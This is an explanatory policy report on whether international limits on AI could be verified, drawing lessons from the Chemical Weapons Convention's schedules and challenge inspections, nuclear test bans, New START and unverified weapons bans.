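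That verdict goes beyond their evidence. AI is not one of the 24 technologies, and their rules excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. Yet they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. AI is also a very broad category, and prohibitions on specific uses pose different verification problems. A large training cluster is easy to see, but its purpose is hard to determine because, as Daley notes, the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software. Nuclear command and control is a niche use, and this low integration should make inspection safer. But integration does not capture how sensitive a single site can be, and few governments would let a rival examine the system that launches their missiles.

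Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could manage behaviour, meaning what states visibly do, instead of capabilities. This favours red lines on use over bans on what an AI system is able to do. They accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a propaganda campaign, but it would be a poor way to prevent the release of an engineered pathogen.

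### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology may not solve the problem of access revealing too much, because in AI improving one part of verification can make another part worse. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it.

Better AI tools for analysing monitoring data may detect more violations, but they can also extract more secrets. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with stronger systems. A monitored state that fears this may provide less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in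 the other country could use this doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the fear of espionage.

Technical evidence can show how likely a monitoring system is to miss a violation, but governments must make the political judgment of how much risk to accept. American and Soviet leaders made this judgment in 1963, when they disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed each year. Daley expects some critics to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an AI agreement is unverifiable.

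Cryptography might let states avoid the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets. An article in Lawfare on privacy-preserving computation describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show another party the result, with proof that it ran the right program on the right data. A state might use this method to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the model. Harack and colleagues likewise suggest that a method that demonstrated compliance and disclosed nothing else might avoid the trade-off altogether.

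Such a proof covers only the computations a state submits, so it would not expose an undeclared data centre. Repeated results can also leak information when a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring records and other sources. Daley wants designers to measure this leakage and let the monitored state check what inspectors collected and kept. He cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

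Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed because monitoring improved, and the sensor in the 1987 missile treaty is evidence that better design can make agreement easier. His argument shows that more powerful monitoring will not necessarily bring states closer to a deal, but it does not show that the loop is inevitable, and he thinks careful design could slow it.

### Exceptions in both directions

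States do sign bans that they cannot check. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, though such agreements may still be easy to check from outside, as the interwar naval treaties were. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clearer example. According to Harack and colleagues, it lacks a verification protocol partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. States could accept this ban and still refuse others they cannot check, because a state that expects little harm from a rival's cheating needs little reassurance. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand much more certainty about AI, given its potential strategic value.

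States may also refuse bans they could check. Daley's example assumes that each country wants warning of what the other is doing. If a large enough lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has little reason to give its rival that warning.

Responding to a related objection about nuclear superiority, Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants to stay ahead should prefer to do so as cheaply as possible, and that an agreement preserving its lead would cost less than a race. But the other side would have to accept that agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Vaynman and Volpe see a similar pattern in nuclear weapons, where China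 seems unwilling to consider limits until it has caught up.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more hopeful, predicting that China would have strong incentives to agree if the United States slowed its own development first and offered a reciprocal audit. Neither government has tested this. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one must ask whether the adversaries are willing to negotiate an agreement before asking how to enforce it.

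## How does the chemical weapons ban check compliance, and what does it miss?

Vaynman and Volpe counted chemical weapons among the technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, yet states agreed to ban them and to let inspectors into their factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few states outside it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The treaty is an obvious model for a checkable ban on a dual-use technology.

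Eight states declared stockpiles totaling more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors verified their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) calls this "a great success". Inspectors can count shells as they go into a furnace, but making sure that nobody builds new weapons is harder because the chemical industry handles many of the ingredients every day.

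### A ban defined by purpose

The treaty bans chemicals according to what people intend to do with them. Under the definition on the OPCW website, any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

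- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

A waterworks, for example, may store tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb, even though chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists. The treaty's definition also applies regardless of a chemical's origin or method of production, so it already covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, including any that an AI system might design.

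The condition about quantity gives inspectors something to check besides a government's word. A laboratory can plausibly say that it keeps a few milligrams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but that would not explain a government's stockpile of fifty tonnes.

### The schedules and their thresholds

Inspectors cannot investigate the purpose of every chemical, so the treaty's routine checks are much narrower. It lists certain chemicals in three schedules and requires states to report on them. The schedules determine only where the checks apply. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full treaty text, specifies that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

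Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their close precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers other high-risk chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that may be made in such quantities. The OPCW can also inspect larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals because, according to a UK government guide (2016), their versatile equipment could make other products.

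| Category | Examples | A site must declare above (per year) | The OPCW may inspect above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams, for medical and research laboratories | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, most sensitive | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Amiton, PFIB | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
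| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The declaration levels for Schedule 2 chemicals come from UK government guidance (2025), and those for unlisted chemicals come from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. According to NACWC's *Thresholds*, inspection levels are generally ten times the declaration levels, so many sites that file declarations never become liable to inspection. Each state is also limited to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes.

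### Following one chemical through the system

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for ballpoint ink and textile dyes. It is in Schedule 2 because it is also a direct ingredient of mustard gas. Suppose an ink company imports 12 tonnes in a year and uses nearly all of it.

Because the company uses more than one tonne, it reports the amount to its national authority, the government office that handles the treaty. The government then sends the OPCW a declaration for the site. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists), the government also declares national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, including imports and exports for each partner country.

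The OPCW can compare what the exporting and importing countries declare about a trade. If the exporter declares shipping 20 tonnes and the importer declares receiving 12, 8 tonnes are unexplained. A shipment may have left in one year and arrived in the next, a clerk may have made a mistake, or someone may have diverted the chemical.

In practice, the OPCW struggles to make such comparisons. According to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report that a working group of its scientific advisers published in March, about 90 states submit declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff type in the non-standard data by hand, and the organisation lacks the structured records it would need to look for anomalies systematically. The working group recommends using an AI system to digitise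 declarations and having experts check the results.

The ink company also exceeds the 10-tonne inspection level, so inspectors can arrive at 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They check whether the declaration is accurate and the site's activities are consistent with the treaty. They might compare purchase records with stocks and output. If the company bought 12 tonnes, turned 11 into ink and has half a tonne in its tanks, they will ask whether ordinary waste explains the other half-tonne. They can also look for equipment that ink production does not need, and take samples to test for Schedule 1 chemicals.

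A company that used 8 tonnes would have to declare that use but would not be subject to routine inspection. A workshop that used 900 kg would not have to declare its site. Ten such workshops could together hold 9 tonnes, although their purchases might still appear in the import totals.

Even among sites above the thresholds, few are inspected in a given year. In 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections, equal to about 5% of the roughly 5,000 sites liable to inspection. Inspectors visit Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites more often, so the share is lower for the rest. Software chooses which Schedule 3 sites to inspect by weighted random selection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The treaty caps inspections for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals at a combined 20 a year in any one country, so a country with 1,000 such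 sites can expect inspectors at no more than 2% of them each year.

Those odds would not deter the state in the earlier example, which would cheat unless it faced at least a 25% chance of timely detection. But a government with a secret programme would probably not put it in a declared factory. Routine inspections mainly make it riskier to hide weapons production inside ordinary industry. A cheating state therefore has to build a separate site, which the routine system is not designed to find.

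### Challenge inspections and managed access

To deal with undeclared sites, the treaty gives every party the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any location in another party's territory. The parties are supposed to try consultation first, and a party asked for clarification has ten days to answer. But a party may demand a challenge inspection before that process finishes.

The accused state has no veto. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable after that:

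1. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of their arrival, it must bring them to the edge of the site.
4. If the two sides disagree about where that edge is, they have up to 72 hours there to settle it.
5. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of reaching the border, and may then stay for up to 84 hours.

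Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings, which they choose. It may also ask them to test only for the presence of listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

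Managed access is a practical way to handle the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. But nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

States have had occasion to request challenge inspections. The United States has accused several other parties of violating the treaty, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating it at the Guantánamo Bay base. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syria in April 2018 should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

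Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it used the 108 hours to clean up. The accuser may also face a request in return. In Syria, speed would also have been a problem. An OPCW fact-finding team was already on its way when the coalition attacked, and it waited about a week in the country before it could visit the site of the suspected chemical attack.

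The right to request an inspection might deter some cheating even if nobody uses it. But it deters less as governments learn that others will make accusations without requesting an inspection.

### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of this stockpile, but its experts kept finding gaps in the declaration and reported for years that they could not consider it accurate and complete. Bashar al-Assad's government did not resolve their questions before it fell in December 2024. Soon afterwards, in its *Statement to the 108th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government still called for help so that Syria could deliver a "full, complete and accurate declaration".

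Syria's new government has let the OPCW follow up. The treaty's parties opened their annual conference in The Hague on 23 November 2026 (Times of Oman, *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties*, 2026). The next day, the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that its teams had verified the destruction in August of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Two days later, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile from the old programme under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, Syrian state news agency, 2026).

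Verification partly worked. The inspectors were right to doubt Assad's declaration, and their work gave other states good grounds for suspicion, but they could not force him to produce the weapons. The breakthrough came from a change of government. An AI treaty could end up in the same position if its inspectors found that a country's declared data centres did not account for all its chips but had no way to find the missing ones.

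Also at the conference, China accused Japan of missing its deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because the dispute is about how fast Japan is destroying the weapons, not whether they exist. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warns that work to find and destroy chemical weapons is also at risk because the United States has halted funding for it.

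### New agents and small batches

The schedules can also fall behind chemistry. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed decades earlier. The general purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon, but no schedule listed Novichoks, so states did not have to declare work on them as Schedule 1 chemicals. The parties agreed to add them, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first chemicals added to the schedules since the treaty began.

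The gap could also have affected a challenge inspection. If the host had restricted sample analysis to listed chemicals, inspectors could have taken samples in a Novichok laboratory without getting a positive result.

Routine inspections also miss small quantities. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring anything. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes plants that can make less than one tonne a year. Making a weapon in these places is still illegal, but inspectors are unlikely to visit. The exemptions make sense if the main danger is a military stockpile, because an army needs tonnes. But inspections with these exemptions offer little protection against terrorists or assassins, who need much less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway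 in 1995 with a few litres of sarin.

### The OPCW's report on AI

The March 2026 report suggests that AI could widen both gaps. Its working group had 15 members from 14 countries and spent 2025 studying the subject. The report describes a widely cited experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Some resembled known warfare agents. The toxicity was only predicted, and making a stable agent from one of the molecules would be much harder. But the report notes that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and still fall outside current controls.

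Other AI tools plan how to make a given molecule. They could suggest routes that avoid the listed ingredients, so a buyer would never appear in a declaration. The OPCW group calls such routes potential "blind spots" and proposes that the organisation use the same tools to find them first.

Cloud laboratories also make compliance harder to check. A customer sends instructions over the internet, and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. A customer could in principle design and make a complex molecule without buying chemicals or equipment, so monitoring those purchases would give "only a partial picture". Evidence of misuse might instead appear in an online platform's records, for example as repeated questions about highly toxic structures from a user who hides their identity. The risk is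 partly a forecast, since the report finds that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research.

The group's recommendations are modest by comparison. It wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, tell them about the treaty's risks, and help governments recognise signs of misuse. It adds that providers could check customers' identities and screen out requests for prohibited chemicals, but the OPCW could only encourage this. The report acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. National authorities can prosecute someone who uses AI to make a chemical weapon, but the treaty does not specifically require AI developers to prevent such misuse.

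### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most transferable part of the design is its combination of a broad ban with narrow, checkable lists. An AI treaty could prohibit developing or using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and also require states to declare a few specific things, such as models that specialise in designing toxic molecules, laboratories that accept remote orders, and general-purpose training runs above a certain size. A developer that stayed just below every threshold would still break the treaty if it helped build a weapon. Negotiators would not need to define every dangerous system in advance, and inspectors would still have specific items to check.

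The general purpose criterion fits red lines on use much better than red lines on behaviour. A general-purpose model that can explain how to make a nerve agent may have millions of legitimate users, and a ban based on purpose would leave it legal. The chemical treaty's nearest equivalent to a behavioural red line is the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, which applies even if a government's intentions are good.

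Quantity is less informative for AI than for chemical weapons. Fifty tonnes of sarin are evidence of a weapons programme, but a single copy of a model can serve both a hospital and a weapons designer. Inspectors can also add up the chemicals that enter and leave a factory, but this kind of accounting doesn't work for models, which can be copied at almost no cost. Chips and electricity are easier to track because they are physical, though their quantities reveal little about what they are used for. A threshold based on them would also go out of date, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability, whereas the amount of mustard gas that anyone can make from a tonne of thiodiglycol is the same as it was in 1997.

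For the same reason, an AI treaty could not rely on lists that change as slowly as the schedules. Several generations of AI models would appear in the 27 months that passed between the Salisbury attack and the new entries. Negotiators could let a technical body update the lists without a full amendment, but governments would then be bound by new obligations they had not individually approved. The broad ban would at least still apply while the lists were being updated, as it did with Novichoks.

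The chemical industry was a more willing partner than AI companies are likely to be. Its trade associations took part in the negotiations and supported the treaty, partly to keep customers and governments from associating them with poison gas. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their countries to join, since the treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The market-access condition that the IDAIS scientists proposed would create a similar incentive for AI. But chemical weapons were a small and unwelcome part of the chemical business, whereas advanced models are the main product of the leading AI companies, and governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets.

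AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because only a small number of companies can train the most advanced models, while the OPCW has to deal with thousands of factories around the world. An inspectorate could visit every one of those companies' declared training sites each year instead of 5% of them. This advantage applies to building frontier models and disappears once someone releases a model for anyone to download.

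Managed access would need the most redesign. A host can log off the computers at a chemical plant without hiding much that matters, because the evidence is in the pipes, tanks and soil, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves. The timetable would also be far too slow. The host has 108 hours, and a one-terabyte file, large enough to hold many powerful models, takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The treaty also exempts people and private cars from searches as they leave the site, so an employee could carry the model out on a portable drive.

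The rule that limits chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present is more promising. Inspectors learn nothing else about the sample, and the privacy-preserving methods discussed earlier aim to limit what they learn about computation in the same way. But those methods cover only what the host submits, whereas a chemical inspector can choose where to take the sample.

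## Have arms bans with verification lasted better than bans without it?

A ban can last in three senses: enough states adopt it for it to matter, it stays legally in force, and states obey it. A ban can stay in force while a member breaks it. No state has withdrawn from the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect, but Syria violated it while remaining a member. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, even though the Soviet Union secretly broke it for most of its first two decades.

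*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that agreements on military AI may do little for security without credible verification. Earlier agreements only partly support that warning, because several bans that nobody can formally verify have stayed in force longer than treaties with inspectors.

| Agreement | How others could check it | Adopted by | In force | Obeyed? |
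|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 (use of gas and germ weapons) | No system, but victims notice | Most states; the US only in 1975 | Since 1928 | Mostly, except against enemies who could not reply in kind |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Remote sensors | Most states, but not France or China | Since 1963 | Almost completely |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No system | Nearly all states | Since 1975 | No: large secret Soviet programme |
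| SALT I missile limits, 1972 | Satellites | US and USSR | 1972–1977 | Largely, even after expiry |
| INF missile ban, 1987 | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | US and USSR | 1988–2019 | For about two decades, by the American account |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No system | More than 100 states | Since 1998 | Apparently |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Global sensor network | Most states, but not all whose ratification it needs | Never | Only North Korea has openly tested since 1998 |
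| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Members' own reports | 166 states by 2025, but not the US, Russia or China | Since 1999; five states have left | Mostly, by members |
| New START, 2010 | Inspections, shared data, satellites | US and Russia | 2011–2026 | Limits largely kept; Russia stopped inspections |

### Nuclear tests

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

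By all three measures the 1963 treaty has lasted well, but it mostly moved testing underground, where about 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history took place. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. Verification may not fully explain why the treaty exempted underground tests, since weapons designers and military leaders wanted to keep testing.

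A later agreement is better evidence that verification matters. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon describes in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Part of the problem was a measurement error. American analysts had calibrated their estimates of test size on explosions in Nevada, but the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves more efficiently, so tests there looked larger than they were.

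The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. In 1976 both governments promised to respect its limit on the size of underground nuclear tests until it took effect, and they seem largely to have done so. In 1988 each country let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion at close range, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with new verification rules. Verification therefore did more to get the treaty ratified than to get it obeyed, and warmer relations between the two countries also helped ratification.

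The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an even more elaborate monitoring system, but it has never taken effect. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Its organisation has still built more than 300 stations and laboratories that record seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. They detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though its yield was below one kiloton.

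Inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect, but they hold practice exercises. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in one in Namibia in November 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which interviewed the organisation's head, Robert Floyd.

The network is weakest at detecting small, muffled tests. An explosion in a large underground cavity can produce a seismic signal up to about 70 times weaker than usual, so a one-kiloton test might look like an explosion of about 14 tonnes of TNT. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the United States alleges China has resumed testing, and that officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the claim. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick,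 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make muffled tests easier to recognise. The dispute with China remains unresolved, even though this is the best monitoring network of any arms agreement.

### From satellites to inspectors

The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Satellites could see submarines under construction and underground silos, which took months to build, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides stayed within the launcher limits but fitted missiles with multiple warheads, and their arsenals grew by thousands. They had also kept to the 1963 test ban while competing in ways it did not cover.

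A companion treaty restricted defences against missiles. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The satellites had detected a serious violation without any inspections, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences of its own, not because of cheating.

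Inspectors first played a large role under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. The right to inspect ended in 2001, although the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Routine inspections had covered only declared missile sites, so continuing them might not have exposed a new missile that Russia was developing elsewhere. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that Russia cheated because inspections had ended.

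The 1991 START treaty and its successor, New START, used inspections to solve the problem that SALT had left open. Under New START, each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. An inspector could pick a missile, look at its front end and count the warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. The two sides made 18 such visits a year before the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes without limits*.

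New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges, and President Vladimir Putin said it would not restore them until Washington ended its support for Ukraine. He said Russia would still observe the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

Russia seems to have largely kept its promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after the suspension, though the department said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. American analysts reached that judgement through national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring, instead of inspections. The main limits thus lasted almost six years longer than the inspections.

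This restraint does not prove that inspections were unnecessary. Both countries had planned their forces around the limits years earlier, partly based on what inspectors had told them, and such plans change slowly. Thomas Wright, a former US National Security Council official, called the treaty's last years a "zombie extension", according to RFE/RL.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after its original ten years and the single five-year extension its text allowed. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the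 United States did.

The American objections are mostly about which countries and weapons a treaty should cover. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START did not limit Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because Russia and the United States should make cuts first. RFE/RL also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised compliance, saying that future arms control must not ignore violations.

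Neither side needs to build new missiles to expand its arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their existing missiles and bombers can carry, though it considers this highly unlikely. It also thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory soon. It suggests that states could instead cooperate in using satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This would largely repeat SALT's approach, and states would again need another way to count warheads.

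Negotiations have barely begun. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman called for talks that would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration contains no limits on weapons and no timetable (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), and Putin said it had no ambitious goals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

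The Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before it negotiates, which was a small sign of movement. Trump said that morning that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". If he described the offer accurately, the two sides disagree over what each should give up, and better monitoring alone would not resolve that disagreement.

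### Four bans without a verification system

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them, and many governments kept large stocks. It has no inspectors, but gas attacks leave casualties, so the victims usually know that someone has broken the rule. The main powers of the Second World War did not use gas against one another on European battlefields. But Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

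The Biological Weapons Convention is much harder to check because it also prohibits possession. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. After joining the treaty, the Soviet government expanded its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

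Governments spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman described the same conflict between access and secrecy.

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to try again. When the group met in Geneva on 7 December 2026, António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The treaty also still lacked a permanent body to assess new science. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures have to cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture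 and equipment as well as to people.

Guterres credited the treaty with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. It may have helped, but armies had other reasons to avoid germ weapons, which are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the attacker's own side.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more straightforward success. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and states agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that it has worked remarkably well so far. But armies give up little under the ban, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether states would keep an unverified ban that required them to give up more.

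The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, prohibits anti-personnel landmines. Members report on their own stockpiles and have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty had 166 parties by December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). But that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice that they were leaving. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

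In *Legality and reality*, Delval and Rogers (2026) attribute the five states' decision to leave to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The states were not responding to cheating by another member. Russia never joined the treaty, and its extensive use of mines in Ukraine is well known, so its neighbours would have learned nothing new from even a perfect inspection system.

Ukraine has not withdrawn, but says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* reports signs that Ukraine has laid new mines, and that the United States supplied Ukraine with mines in 2024, breaking a 32-year moratorium on exports. These breaches are known because mines leave evidence and campaigners look for it. In this case, states and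 campaigners can see much of what is happening but lack the means to stop it.

### Value, stigma and retaliation

Comparative studies of weapon bans give verification a modest role. Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present, and counted an attempt as successful only if it restrained what states did. They argue that success depends on a ban's desirability and feasibility. A ban is more desirable when the weapon seems more horrible and has less military value. Its feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it, whether they can check each other's compliance, and how many must take part.

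They also summarise two earlier studies by legal scholars. Sean Watts lists six factors that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof lists eight that affect whether a ban succeeds. Neither list includes verification. Both scholars consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor.

Military value explains much of the pattern. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but no other weapon does what they do, so the states that have them keep them. Military value can also defeat a rule whose breaches everyone notices, as it did in submarine warfare. A 1936 agreement required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A submarine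 that surfaced to help a crew lost the concealment it needed to survive, and no monitoring system could have changed that.

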